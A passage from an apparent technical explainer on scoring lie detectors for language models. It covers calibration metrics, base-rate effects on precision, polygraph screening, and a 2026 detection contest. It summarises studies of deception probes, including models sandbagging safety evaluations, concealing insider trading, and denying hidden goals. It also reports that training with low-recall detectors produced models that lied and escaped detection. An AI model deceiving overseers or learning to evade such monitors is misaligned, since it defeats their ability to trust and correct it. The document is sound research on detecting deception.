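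Even if we trust the table of roles, the low average explains only about half of the calibration error. The gap between 73% and 52%, squared, is 0.042. With a Brier score of 0.28, an uncertainty of 0.20 and almost no resolution, reliability must be about 0.08. The other half comes from scores that go up and down between statements without the share of lies following them. In other words, the players underestimated how common lies were and overestimated how well they could pick them out. (This assumes that the tables describe the same judgements. It's also possible that the scores are WOLF's running averages of each player's suspicion, not ratings of single statements.)

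The word "predictive" is less well supported. The AUROC is barely above chance, and in the table of deception types, honest statements drew slightly more suspicion (57.1%) than deceptive ones (56.5%).

### What recalibration could gain

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that adjusting the calibration could improve detection. We can estimate by how much. For a weak judge whose scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory,

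resolution ≈ (*b* × (1 − *b*))² × d′²

With a base rate of 70% and the d′ of 0.21 that corresponds to WOLF's AUROC, resolution is about 0.002, so perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score from about 0.28 to 0.208. Answering 0.7 every time would lower it nearly as much, to 0.21, without using the players' scores.

About two-thirds of the recalibrated scores would fall between 0.66 and 0.74. These probabilities would be calibrated, but they would hardly help anyone choose whom to vote out. With a threshold of 0.5, the players would flag nearly every statement. AUROC would also stay at about 0.56, provided that recalibration keeps the scores in the same order.

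Recalibration helps more when a judge ranks well but gives poorly calibrated probabilities. *Temperature scaling*, a common method, converts each score to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) and divides by a constant. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a classifier trained to check whether answers are correct. Its probabilities were already reasonably calibrated, and dividing their log-odds by 1.75 made them almost perfectly calibrated. This method leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it couldn't correct an average that is too low, as in WOLF's table of roles. Correcting that would also require adding a constant to the log-odds.

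Either method needs labelled statements, ideally from the setting where the judge will be used. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a correction fitted on one task transfers to another for language-model judges, which it says earlier work on their confidence left untested. A judge recalibrated on hotel reviews may still be miscalibrated in an interrogation.

### Low Brier scores when lies are rare

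If 1% of statements are lies, a judge that gives every statement a 0.01 probability of being a lie gets a Brier score of 0.0099. That is much better than WOLF's 0.28, even though the judge's scores don't distinguish lies from truths.

The invented judge from the opening example, which flags 80% of lies and 10% of truths, hardly improves on the constant answer, even with calibrated probabilities. At this base rate, those probabilities are 0.075 for a flagged statement and 0.002 for a cleared one, which give a Brier score of 0.0094. If the judge instead gave 1 for flagged statements and 0 for cleared ones, its flags would be the same, but its score would be 0.101, ten times worse than the constant answer's.

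Brier scores from sets with different base rates therefore can't be compared directly, and a low score doesn't establish good calibration. In Hoessly's simulations, a forecast that was 10 percentage points too high for everybody got 0.064 in a population where most outcomes were easy to predict, while a perfect forecast got 0.167 where the true risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores language models' confidence on four-choice questions, nonetheless says that lower values indicate better calibration. Its baseline is 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25%. But a model that is right 90% of the time can get 0.09 by stating 90% every time, which doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

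The skill score partly solves this problem. It is 0 for the constant answer and 0.05 for the calibrated judge, which shows that the judge is useful. But 0.05 still seems low for a judge whose flags raise the odds of a lie eightfold.

Another remedy is to calculate the Brier score separately for lies and truths. The judge that always answers 0.01 gets 0.98 on lies and 0.0001 on truths, which makes its failure on lies plain. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that classifiers trained on uneven classes systematically gave rare-class cases too low a probability of belonging to that class, although overall calibration looked good. They proposed averaging many models, each calibrated on a balanced sample, and reported large gains on the rare class with little loss of overall calibration.

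A poor score on lies isn't always a fault, though. The calibrated judge gets 0.88 on lies because even the statements it flags are only 7.5% likely to be lies, and it correctly gives them that low probability. Researchers need to report the scores on both lies and truths, since neither is proper on its own: always answering 1 is perfect on lies, and always answering 0 is perfect on truths. Averaging the two equally doesn't reward honest probabilities either, because a judge then does best by answering as though half of all statements were lies.

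The *log score*, the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened), is a proper alternative that reacts more strongly to rare events. If a statement turns out to be a lie, a judge that gave it a lie probability of 0.01 gets 4.6 and one that gave it 0.001 gets 6.9, whereas their squared errors are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998). *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's split to proper scores in general, including the log score. Measured against the constant answer, the calibrated judge's skill is 0.24 on the log score, compared with 0.05 on the Brier score. However, one lie given a probability of exactly 0 makes the log score infinite. Language models do sometimes state 0% or 100%, so researchers have to cap the probabilities, and the result can then depend on the cap.

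### Calibration of language-model judges

A *reliability diagram* shows calibration by plotting the observed frequency in each bin against the average stated probability. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the numbers for such a diagram. A language-model judge compared two answers, A and B, in each of 490 pairs. Its probability that A was better came either from what it wrote when asked for a probability or from its token probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words.

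| Bin | Written: average | Written: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The written probabilities were off by 0.12 on average and the token probabilities by 0.27. The written ones were informative at the extremes, but in the middle three bins a higher probability was little help in telling which answer was better. Other judges may show the opposite pattern. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that either kind can be well calibrated while the other isn't, and asks researchers to state which they tested.

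*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, a typical choice. For the invented judge with three scores, ECE is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14.

ECE is easy to read, but a judge that always answers with the base rate gets a perfect 0 without distinguishing lies from truths. Errors within a bin can also cancel. If half the statements in a bin score 0.62 and 78% of them are lies, and the other half score 0.78 and 62% are lies, the bin shows no error, although the scores are in the wrong order. When lies are rare, nearly every statement may land in the lowest bin, and ECE then barely reflects the few high scores that people would act on. Reporting AUROC alongside ECE adds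 a measure of discrimination, but Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object that there is no meaningful way to combine the two numbers when one judge has the better ECE and another has the better AUROC.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured the stated confidence of 14 language models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one subtly wrong. Confidence here means the judge's probability that its own verdict is right, so a suspicion of 0.1 would count as 90% confidence in "truthful". ECE ranged from 0.12 to 0.74, and Tian and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is widespread.

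The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.71, and ten of the 14 were above 0.25, the score a model would get by always stating 50%. Each model's accuracy is also reported, so we can calculate the score it would have got by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time. Only two models did better than that baseline: DeepSeek-R1-0528 (0.13 against 0.18) and Qwen3-235B-A22B (0.16 against 0.17). GPT-4o was right about half the time, which gives a baseline of about 0.25, but it scored 0.40.

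These results may overstate the problem. Some models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, as low as 20% for Mistral-Nemo, so the scoring probably counted more than wrong choices as errors. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was judging lies. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a language model is right 90% of the time when it says it is "90% sure" without checking it against labelled cases.

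Because the Brier score is proper, developers can also use it to train models. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes language models on a version of the score. A model minimises this version by stating the available confidence level closest to its true chance of being right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) leaves the judge unchanged and uses the Brier score to train a small linear model on the judge's internal activations. It reports that this gave better calibration than the other methods tested.

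### Moving a probability to a new base rate

A judge calibrated on a test set will be miscalibrated wherever lies are more or less common. If its scores on lies and on truths otherwise keep the same distributions, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives the correction. We divide out the old base-rate odds and multiply by the new ones:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a judge is calibrated on a set in which half the statements are lies, and it gives a statement 0.9. That score means the odds of a lie are 9 to 1, and the base-rate odds are 1 to 1. If only 5% of statements are lies where the judge will be used, the base-rate odds fall to 1 to 19 and the statement's odds fall to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. Most statements that score 0.9 there would therefore be true, and anyone who still read the score as a 90% chance of a lie would wrongly suspect the people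 who made them.

The correction multiplies the odds of every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. It requires scores that were already calibrated and a reasonable estimate of the new base rate, which may be hard to get when nobody knows how often people are lying.

### What the Brier score assumes about costs

Like accuracy, the Brier score gives the two kinds of error equal weight, so a truth scored 0.9 is penalized as much as a lie scored 0.1. But it still takes into account that one kind of error may be more serious than the other. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) shows that the Brier score is an average of the losses over a whole range of assumptions about how serious each kind of error is.

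Let a false alarm cost 2*c* and a missed lie 2 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is between 0 and 1. Someone who trusts the scores as probabilities will flag a statement if its score is above *c*, because that minimises the expected cost. If we don't know *c* in advance, we can average over all its values equally:

- A truth with score *s* raises a false alarm whenever *c* is below *s*. Its average cost is the area under 2*c* from 0 to *s*, which is *s*².
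- A lie with score *s* escapes whenever *c* is above *s*. Its average cost is the area under 2 × (1 − *c*) from *s* to 1, which is (1 − *s*)².

These are the squared errors of the Brier score. (Flores and colleagues state the same result without the factor of 2, which doesn't change how judges compare.)

The result depends on people using the scores as probabilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a model with an AUROC of 0.791 and a Brier score of 0.328 to one with 0.671 and 0.231. If users set the threshold equal to *c*, each model's average loss equals its Brier score, so the second model has the lower loss even though it ranks cases less well. If users instead choose what share of cases to flag and flag those with the highest scores, the average losses are 0.188 and 0.248, so the first model has the lower loss.

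Averaging over all costs is open to criticism. Flores and colleagues discuss a 2017 paper by Assel and colleagues, who argued that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would consider. In lie detection, too, if missing a lie is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm, *c* is between 0.01 and 0.1, less than a tenth of the range the score averages over. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that equal weighting may be unrealistic in many situations, but defend it as the simplest choice when little is known.

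Flores and colleagues address this by averaging only over plausible thresholds. They move any score outside the chosen range to the nearer endpoint, calculate the Brier score, subtract the Brier score a perfect judge would get after the same adjustment, and divide by the width of the range. With a range of 0.01 to 0.1, a truth scored 0.3 counts the same as one scored 0.9, because users would flag both at every threshold in the range.

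They tried this on models of breast cancer risk, for which guidelines put the treatment threshold between 1.66% and 3%. Three of the models had Brier scores of 0.0263, although their AUROCs ranged from 0.574 to 0.606. A fourth, built around a 2% threshold, had a much worse Brier score of 0.0415 but the lowest loss of the four within the range of thresholds that doctors use.

It also seems safer for the user, rather than the judge, to weigh the harm of a false accusation against that of a missed lie. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that when the penalty for wrong answers was raised, language models' stated confidence stayed about as well calibrated as before, but the models failed to use it to decide when to abstain. A language model asked for a yes-or-no verdict may likewise fail to account for the harm of a false accusation, even if the probability it states is well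 calibrated.

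## A probe with one false alarm in a hundred: what happens when lies are rare

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports lie detectors that caught 95% to 99% of a language model's deceptive responses while flagging only 1% of ordinary chat. By comparison, the Werewolf players in WOLF flagged 57% of lies and 44% of truths. But if only one response in 1,000 is a lie, more than nine in ten of the Apollo detectors' flags would still be wrong.

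### How the Apollo probes work

The detectors are *linear probes*. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of one), every layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation from one layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that the total tends to be high for deceptive text and low for honest text. The score for a response is the average of these totals over its tokens.

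Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared two training sets, one made of responses to simple role-playing scenarios and the other built from contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. As Cooney and colleagues describe the second method, the model reads one of the instructions and then a factual statement with its last five words removed. The probe learns from the activations at the last five remaining tokens. Because the model hasn't reached the end of the statement, the probe has to pick up the effect of the instruction.

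The tests used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations unlike the probe's training data. The model deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, played a dishonest car salesman, and acted as a trading assistant that hid its use of insider tips. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of responses in chats unrelated to deception. The recall and the false alarm rate therefore come from different material. The 1% doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest trading report, or an honest answer about how confidence tricks work. That matters because the probe sometimes reacts to the topic of deception when nobody is deceiving anyone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that their probes are promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

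### What later tests found

When Cooney and colleagues tried to replicate the probes, they could reproduce the published recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of single-token scores, pooled across all the chat responses. To flag 1% of responses, it should have averaged the scores within each response and used the 99th percentile of those averages. With this correction, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Since recall fell, the corrected threshold must be stricter, so the original one would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

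Cooney and colleagues also trained probes of this kind on newer models. When they prompted the models to lie, median balanced accuracy was 0.85 and AUROC was 0.91. For models trained to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender, these fell to 0.52 and 0.75. If false alarms had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean a recall of about 5%. The probe did no better when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide that it knew the user's gender, so the training doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop.

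A probe can even rank lies below truths. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on direct lies and tested them on a model that falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. AUROC was between 0.12 and 0.19 for all five main probe types. Reversing the scores would fix the results on this test but ruin them on another, a game in which the model had to convince the user of something false. The simplest probe had an AUROC of up to 0.84 on that game.

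Researchers disagree about the remedy. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single improved probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results would have raised it by 0.108. They recommend matching probes to specific threats, but in practice nobody knows in advance which kind of lie to expect.

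Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, blames narrow training data instead. Probes trained on a wider range of writing styles had an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. *Telling FIBS* supports this view. It used far more varied training data and more complex probes, and it reports good detection of models denying a hidden goal, the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed. Moustafa and colleagues found no benefit from mixing types of lie, but they trained on 1,000 examples, while *Telling FIBS* used more than 160,000.

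The 95% to 99% figure is therefore best read as a 2025 result on one model and a few kinds of deception. It is still a useful example, because the problem with rare lies remains even if every published figure holds.

### Precision from 10% lies to 0.01%

Suppose a probe has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and it checks a million responses.

| Lies among responses | Lies caught | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per lie caught |
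|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 105 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the responses are honest in every row but the first. The number of lies caught falls by a factor of ten with each row. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, a flag from this probe multiplies the odds of a lie by 95. That is very strong evidence, but at a base rate of 0.01% the odds start at 1 to 9,999.

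At a base rate of 0.1%, catching every lie would raise the probe's precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. With the corrected recall of 73.2%, precision would be 6.8%. The false alarm rate matters much more, since doubling it to 2% would cut precision from 8.7% to 4.5%. The false alarm rate would have to be slightly lower than the base rate for half the flags to be right.

A stricter threshold would help more. If the scores follow the equal-width bell curves of signal detection theory, moving this probe's threshold until only 0.1% of honest responses exceed it would lower recall from 95% to 81%. Precision at a base rate of 0.1% would rise from 8.7% to 45%, which is probably a good trade for a team that has to read every flagged response.

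Real scores don't always behave this way. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for misleading reports by AI agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. They fed records of the agents' work to another language model and trained probes on that model's activations. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With equal bell curves, its recall would be about 79% at a 2% false alarm rate and 71% at 1%. Its actual recall was 56.8% at 2% and 18.9% at 1%.

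Tightening the threshold to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% therefore also cut the number of lies caught by two-thirds. At a base rate of 1%, precision would fall from 22% to 16%, so the stricter threshold would have both lower recall and lower precision. Some honest records must have scored higher than most of the deceptive ones, which the AUROC of 0.979 doesn't show.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

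The National Research Council faced the same problem with polygraph tests of staff at American nuclear weapons laboratories. Its 2003 report uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90. The Council considered this more accurate than a real polygraph was likely to be. The last two rows below are calculated from the report's counts.

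| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Precision of "fail" | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |

With the sensitive threshold, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight spies. The strict threshold classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but lets eight of the ten spies pass. Passing everyone without a test would be 99.9% accurate. The Council concluded that the test left the laboratories with an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats.

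A probe with the rates in the earlier table would do much better on the same workforce. It would catch nine or ten spies and raise about 100 false alarms, but only 8.7% of the people it flagged would be spies.

The Council noted that medicine uses imperfect tests for screening, but rarely for such uncommon conditions. When it does screen for them, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or doctors have a better test for those who screen positive. The polygraph had no such follow-up test. The Council therefore advised using a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

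AI developers are in a better position, because they can often check a flagged response against the model's written reasoning or the record of what it did. Suppose a second check is ten times as likely to flag a lie as a truth, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. At a base rate of 0.1%, a response that both flag has about a 49% chance of being a lie, compared with 8.7% for one flagged by the probe alone. The gain will be smaller if both tend to flag the same honest responses.

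The Council also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other security measures. Trusting a probe's "truthful" verdicts too much carries the same risk, because when lies are rare, nearly all responses are honest anyway.

### Recall at a fixed false alarm rate

Researchers who study privacy attacks on machine-learning models ran into this problem earlier. In a typical attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Papers often reported AUROC, which averages over everybody. But an attack that exposes one person in 1,000 with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest is a serious breach of privacy, and its AUROC is only 0.5005. Another attack could have the same AUROC by doing slightly better than chance on everyone, which would not seriously threaten anyone's privacy.

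The same thing can happen with lie detectors. Suppose judge A gives one lie in ten a higher score than any truth and scores everything else at random. Judge B's scores for truths and lies follow two bell curves of equal width that almost completely overlap. Both judges have an AUROC of 0.55, but at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, judge A catches 10.1% of lies and judge B catches 0.18%. With a higher threshold, judge A could catch 10% of lies with no false alarms.

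Privacy researchers have proposed reporting recall at a fixed, very low false alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. This suits lie detection because the result doesn't depend on how common lies are in the test set. It also makes two detectors tested on the same data easy to compare, even when both have an AUROC of 0.99.

A judge like A would be more useful against a model that lies often. If a model tells 20 lies and the judge has an independent one-in-ten chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 88%. If a single lie does all the damage, the chance is only 10%. Recall at a low false alarm rate is therefore a good measure of a detector meant to expose habitual lying. Recall at a looser threshold also matters when the detector has to catch a one-off lie with serious consequences.

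The second part of the proposal is to draw ROC curves with logarithmic scales on both axes. On an ordinary plot, false alarm rates below 1% take up only the leftmost hundredth of the width, but on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, they take up half.

These axes also make precision easier to see. Recall equals the false alarm rate multiplied by the likelihood ratio of a flag, so

log(recall) = log(false alarm rate) + log(likelihood ratio)

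On an ROC plot with logarithmic axes, a judge that flags at random falls on the diagonal, and any other judge's height above the diagonal is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. At a given base rate, all points with the same precision therefore fall on a line parallel to the diagonal. But the logarithmic scale squeezes high recalls together. The gap between 80% and 99% recall almost disappears, although a judge with 80% recall misses 20 times as many lies as one with 99%.

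Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that detectors in real use need strict limits on false alarms, but they report AUROC and the recall at a threshold of 0.5. They explain that they wanted to know how well a model's activations separate lies from truths, not to build a working detector. AUROC measures that separation without requiring a threshold.

That is a fair defence of AUROC, but not of the recall figures, which depend on a threshold and come without a false alarm rate. On multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, for example, one of their probes had a recall of 76% and an AUROC of 0.31. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, that probe would also flag about 92% of the honest answers, so a reader who saw only the recall would wrongly think it worked.

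### How many examples it takes

A claim about a very low false alarm rate requires a lot of honest statements. Suppose a judge flags none of *n* honest statements. If its true false alarm rate is *r* and the statements are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *r*) to the power *n*. The largest *r* that we can't reject at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%, which gives

upper limit on the false alarm rate ≈ 3 / *n*

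(The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded.) Finding no false alarms in 300 honest statements shows only that the false alarm rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 statements, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. If there is one false alarm, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the test for 0.1% needs about 4,700 statements. Even a judge with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 3,000 statements, so a developer should plan for a larger test.

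Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set their detector's threshold with about 300 validation examples, too few to measure very low false alarm rates. A threshold that caught 50% to 60% of lies produced no false alarms, so the examples gave no basis for choosing a stricter one. On their much larger main data set, the false alarm rate at 50% recall was about 0.1%. At that rate, 300 examples would produce no false alarms about three-quarters of the time, even if all of them were honest. Cundy and Gleave note that telling such strict thresholds apart would take thousands of examples.

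Thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate are unreliable for the same reason. With 500 honest statements, the top 1% is five statements, and one or two unusual ones can greatly change both the threshold and the recall.

Recall is uncertain too if there are few lies. If a judge catches 24 of 30 lies, its measured recall is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 66% to 94%. Halving its width would take four times as many lies, or 120.

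Finding those lies in real use may be impractical. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample would need about 30,000 responses to include 30 lies, and somebody would have to label all of them correctly. Researchers can instead measure recall on deliberately produced lies and the false alarm rate on ordinary conversations, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did, which makes large samples practical. However, deliberately produced lies may be easier to detect than real ones, and adding more examples won't correct for that.

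### Choosing the threshold from costs

A false alarm rate of 1% is a convention. Someone who can estimate the cost of each kind of error can calculate a better threshold. Suppose a statement has a probability *p* of being a lie. If we flag it, we risk a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm. If we clear it, the expected cost is *p* × cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

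*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This assumes that correct verdicts do no harm. For instance, if a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed lie, the threshold for an accusation is 90%. The same judge could reasonably use a far lower threshold for sending transcripts to a reviewer.

If a probe gives only flags, the last column of the earlier table shows when they are worth acting on. At a base rate of 0.1%, the probe raises 10.5 false alarms for every lie it catches, so its flags are worth acting on only if missing a lie is more than 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.01%, missing a lie has to be more than 105 times as bad.

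The table shows the total loss for a million responses at a base rate of 0.1%, counting each false alarm as a loss of 1. The last column uses the 81% recall from the bell curves.

| Cost of a missed lie | No probe | Threshold at 1% false alarms | Threshold at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 190,000 |

If a missed lie is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the probe with the 1% threshold is slightly worse than no probe, but the stricter threshold reduces the total harm from errors by about 70%. If a missed lie is 1,000 times as bad, the 1% threshold is much better, although over 90% of its flags are wrong.

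The rule for *p* requires calibrated probabilities, which a probe's raw scores usually aren't. An equivalent rule uses the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how many times more common that score is among lies than among truths. We should flag a statement when

likelihood ratio > (truths per lie) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio has to be above about 100 if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but only above about 1 if a miss is 1,000 times as bad.

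Under both rules, every false alarm counts equally. But a reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may stop reading carefully. A team with limited time may therefore do better to set the threshold so that it produces only as many flags as the team can check properly.

### Lie detectors in training

The harm done by a miss can also depend on the number of misses, as it did when Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used lie detectors to help train language models. Developers often train a model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. If those people believe a convincing lie, the training rewards the model for telling it. Cundy and Gleave studied a possible remedy in which a probe checks each response and sends suspicious ones to a more expensive reviewer who can recognise lies.

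Training produced mostly honest models when the detector's recall was high. At low recall, a method that let the model try out its own responses produced models that usually lied and escaped detection. A method that used only ready-made responses was much less sensitive to recall. Penalising the model for moving too far from an honest starting point also helped keep the model honest.

A missed lie therefore does more harm in training than in ordinary monitoring. Besides its direct harm, it earns the model a reward, and enough such rewards can teach the model which lies the detector misses. The threshold formula uses a fixed value for the harm from a miss, so it would set the threshold too high here unless the developer allowed for this effect.

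False alarms also matter. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of its method that drops the expensive reviewer and penalises every flagged response during training. This version worked about as well as the full method as long as the detector rarely flagged honest responses. A reviewer can correct a false alarm, though this takes some time, but without a reviewer, training penalises the model for an honest answer.

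Both studies used the same artificial data set, in which each lie contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a monitor reading only the text could easily catch such lies. The studies are therefore better evidence of how a detector's errors affect training than of how well probes would find lies that leave no trace in the text.

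## A lie-detection contest that changed its metric: good rankings with bad thresholds

Nineteen teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a month-long contest in July 2026 to build lie detectors for language models. Each detector had to give every transcript a suspicion score and a yes-or-no verdict. For three weeks the leaderboard ranked entries by balanced accuracy, which depends on the verdicts. It then switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the transcripts.

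The two measures can differ widely. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group that led the contest for most of the month, published both measures for its own entries and the organisers' baselines. On one set of transcripts, a baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.950 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635. The probe usually scored lies higher than truths, but its threshold was in the wrong place to separate them.

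### How the contest worked

Cadenza Labs, which researches lie detection, led the contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for running experiments on the internals of large models. The transcripts came from models in three families (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super) with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some of these models were fine-tuned versions that lied in different styles, such as a Gemma model that called Somalia a kind of pasta. A reply counted as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gave when it wasn't under pressure to lie.

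Teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes, and the leaderboard scored it on two validation sets, Iris and Notus. In the black-box track, detectors read the conversation, questioned the suspect model and used a smaller trusted model as a judge. In the white-box track, they could also read the suspect's activations and token probabilities.

In EleutherAI's black-box detector, the judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of plain factual claims. Finally, it chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the options in a different order each time. The white-box version also measured how strongly the suspect model itself preferred "no" to "yes" when asked whether the reply was accurate and honest.

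The switch of metric affected the weekly leaderboard more than the final prizes, because Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*, the contest's web page, had announced before the start that average AUROC on hidden test sets would decide the final ranking. The page gave no reason for this choice, and EleutherAI gives none for the mid-contest switch.

EleutherAI's white-box score rose from 0.890 to 0.945 after the metric changed. Its final table lists both scores for the same entry, so the increase came from the new metric. Changing the metric can also reorder entries. Averaged over both validation sets and all three model families, one baseline probe scored higher than another on AUROC (0.644 vs. 0.632) but lower on balanced accuracy (0.538 vs. 0.555).

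On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI in both tracks, with AUROCs of roughly 0.97 and 0.95. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden test, which averaged AUROC over ten data sets. The white-box winner on that test scored each transcript by the suspect model's own judgement of it. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that their own detector, which reads activations, would have come 16th of 30.

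### Measuring the cost of a misplaced threshold

We can estimate how well a detector's verdicts would have done with a better threshold. With the equal-width bell curves of signal detection theory, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold is midway between the centres for truths and lies. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

best balanced accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

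An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of 2.33 and a best balanced accuracy of 0.878. Subtracting the actual balanced accuracy from the best one estimates how much the threshold lowered it. The table applies this calculation to some of EleutherAI's figures.

| Detector and transcripts | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge, Iris (average) | 0.961 | 0.894 | 0.821 | 0.073 |
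| Baseline judge, Notus (average) | 0.556 | 0.540 | 0.541 | 0 |
| Mean probe, Qwen on Iris | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.635 | 0.243 |
| Follow-up probe, Qwen on Iris | 0.989 | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.129 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, Qwen on Iris | 0.854 | 0.772 | 0.500 | 0.272 |
| EleutherAI white-box, Qwen on Iris | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.965 | −0.009 |

EleutherAI considers Iris too easy because the baseline judge had an AUROC of 0.961 before anyone submitted anything. But that judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.821, which means its error rates on lies and on truths averaged about 18%. By this estimate, a better threshold would have cut that average by about 40%. On Notus, the judge's threshold was as good as it could be, but its verdicts were hardly better than guessing because it ranked lies and truths poorly.

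The mean probe's threshold would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations from the midpoint to produce its balanced accuracy of 0.635. If the threshold was too high, the probe caught 27% of lies and flagged 0.2% of truths. If it was too low, the probe caught 99.8% of lies and flagged 73% of truths. These two very different detectors would have the same balanced accuracy. The Did-You-Lie probe, with a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500, almost certainly classified every transcript the same way.

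The estimate isn't a strict upper limit, since real scores don't follow equal bell curves exactly. EleutherAI's white-box detector slightly exceeded it on the Qwen transcripts and also on average (0.890 against an estimated 0.883), so its thresholds were about as good as they could have been on these sets. This may be partly because EleutherAI could see its balanced accuracy after each submission, and it made 26 submissions in the first two weeks alone.

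### Why thresholds don't carry over

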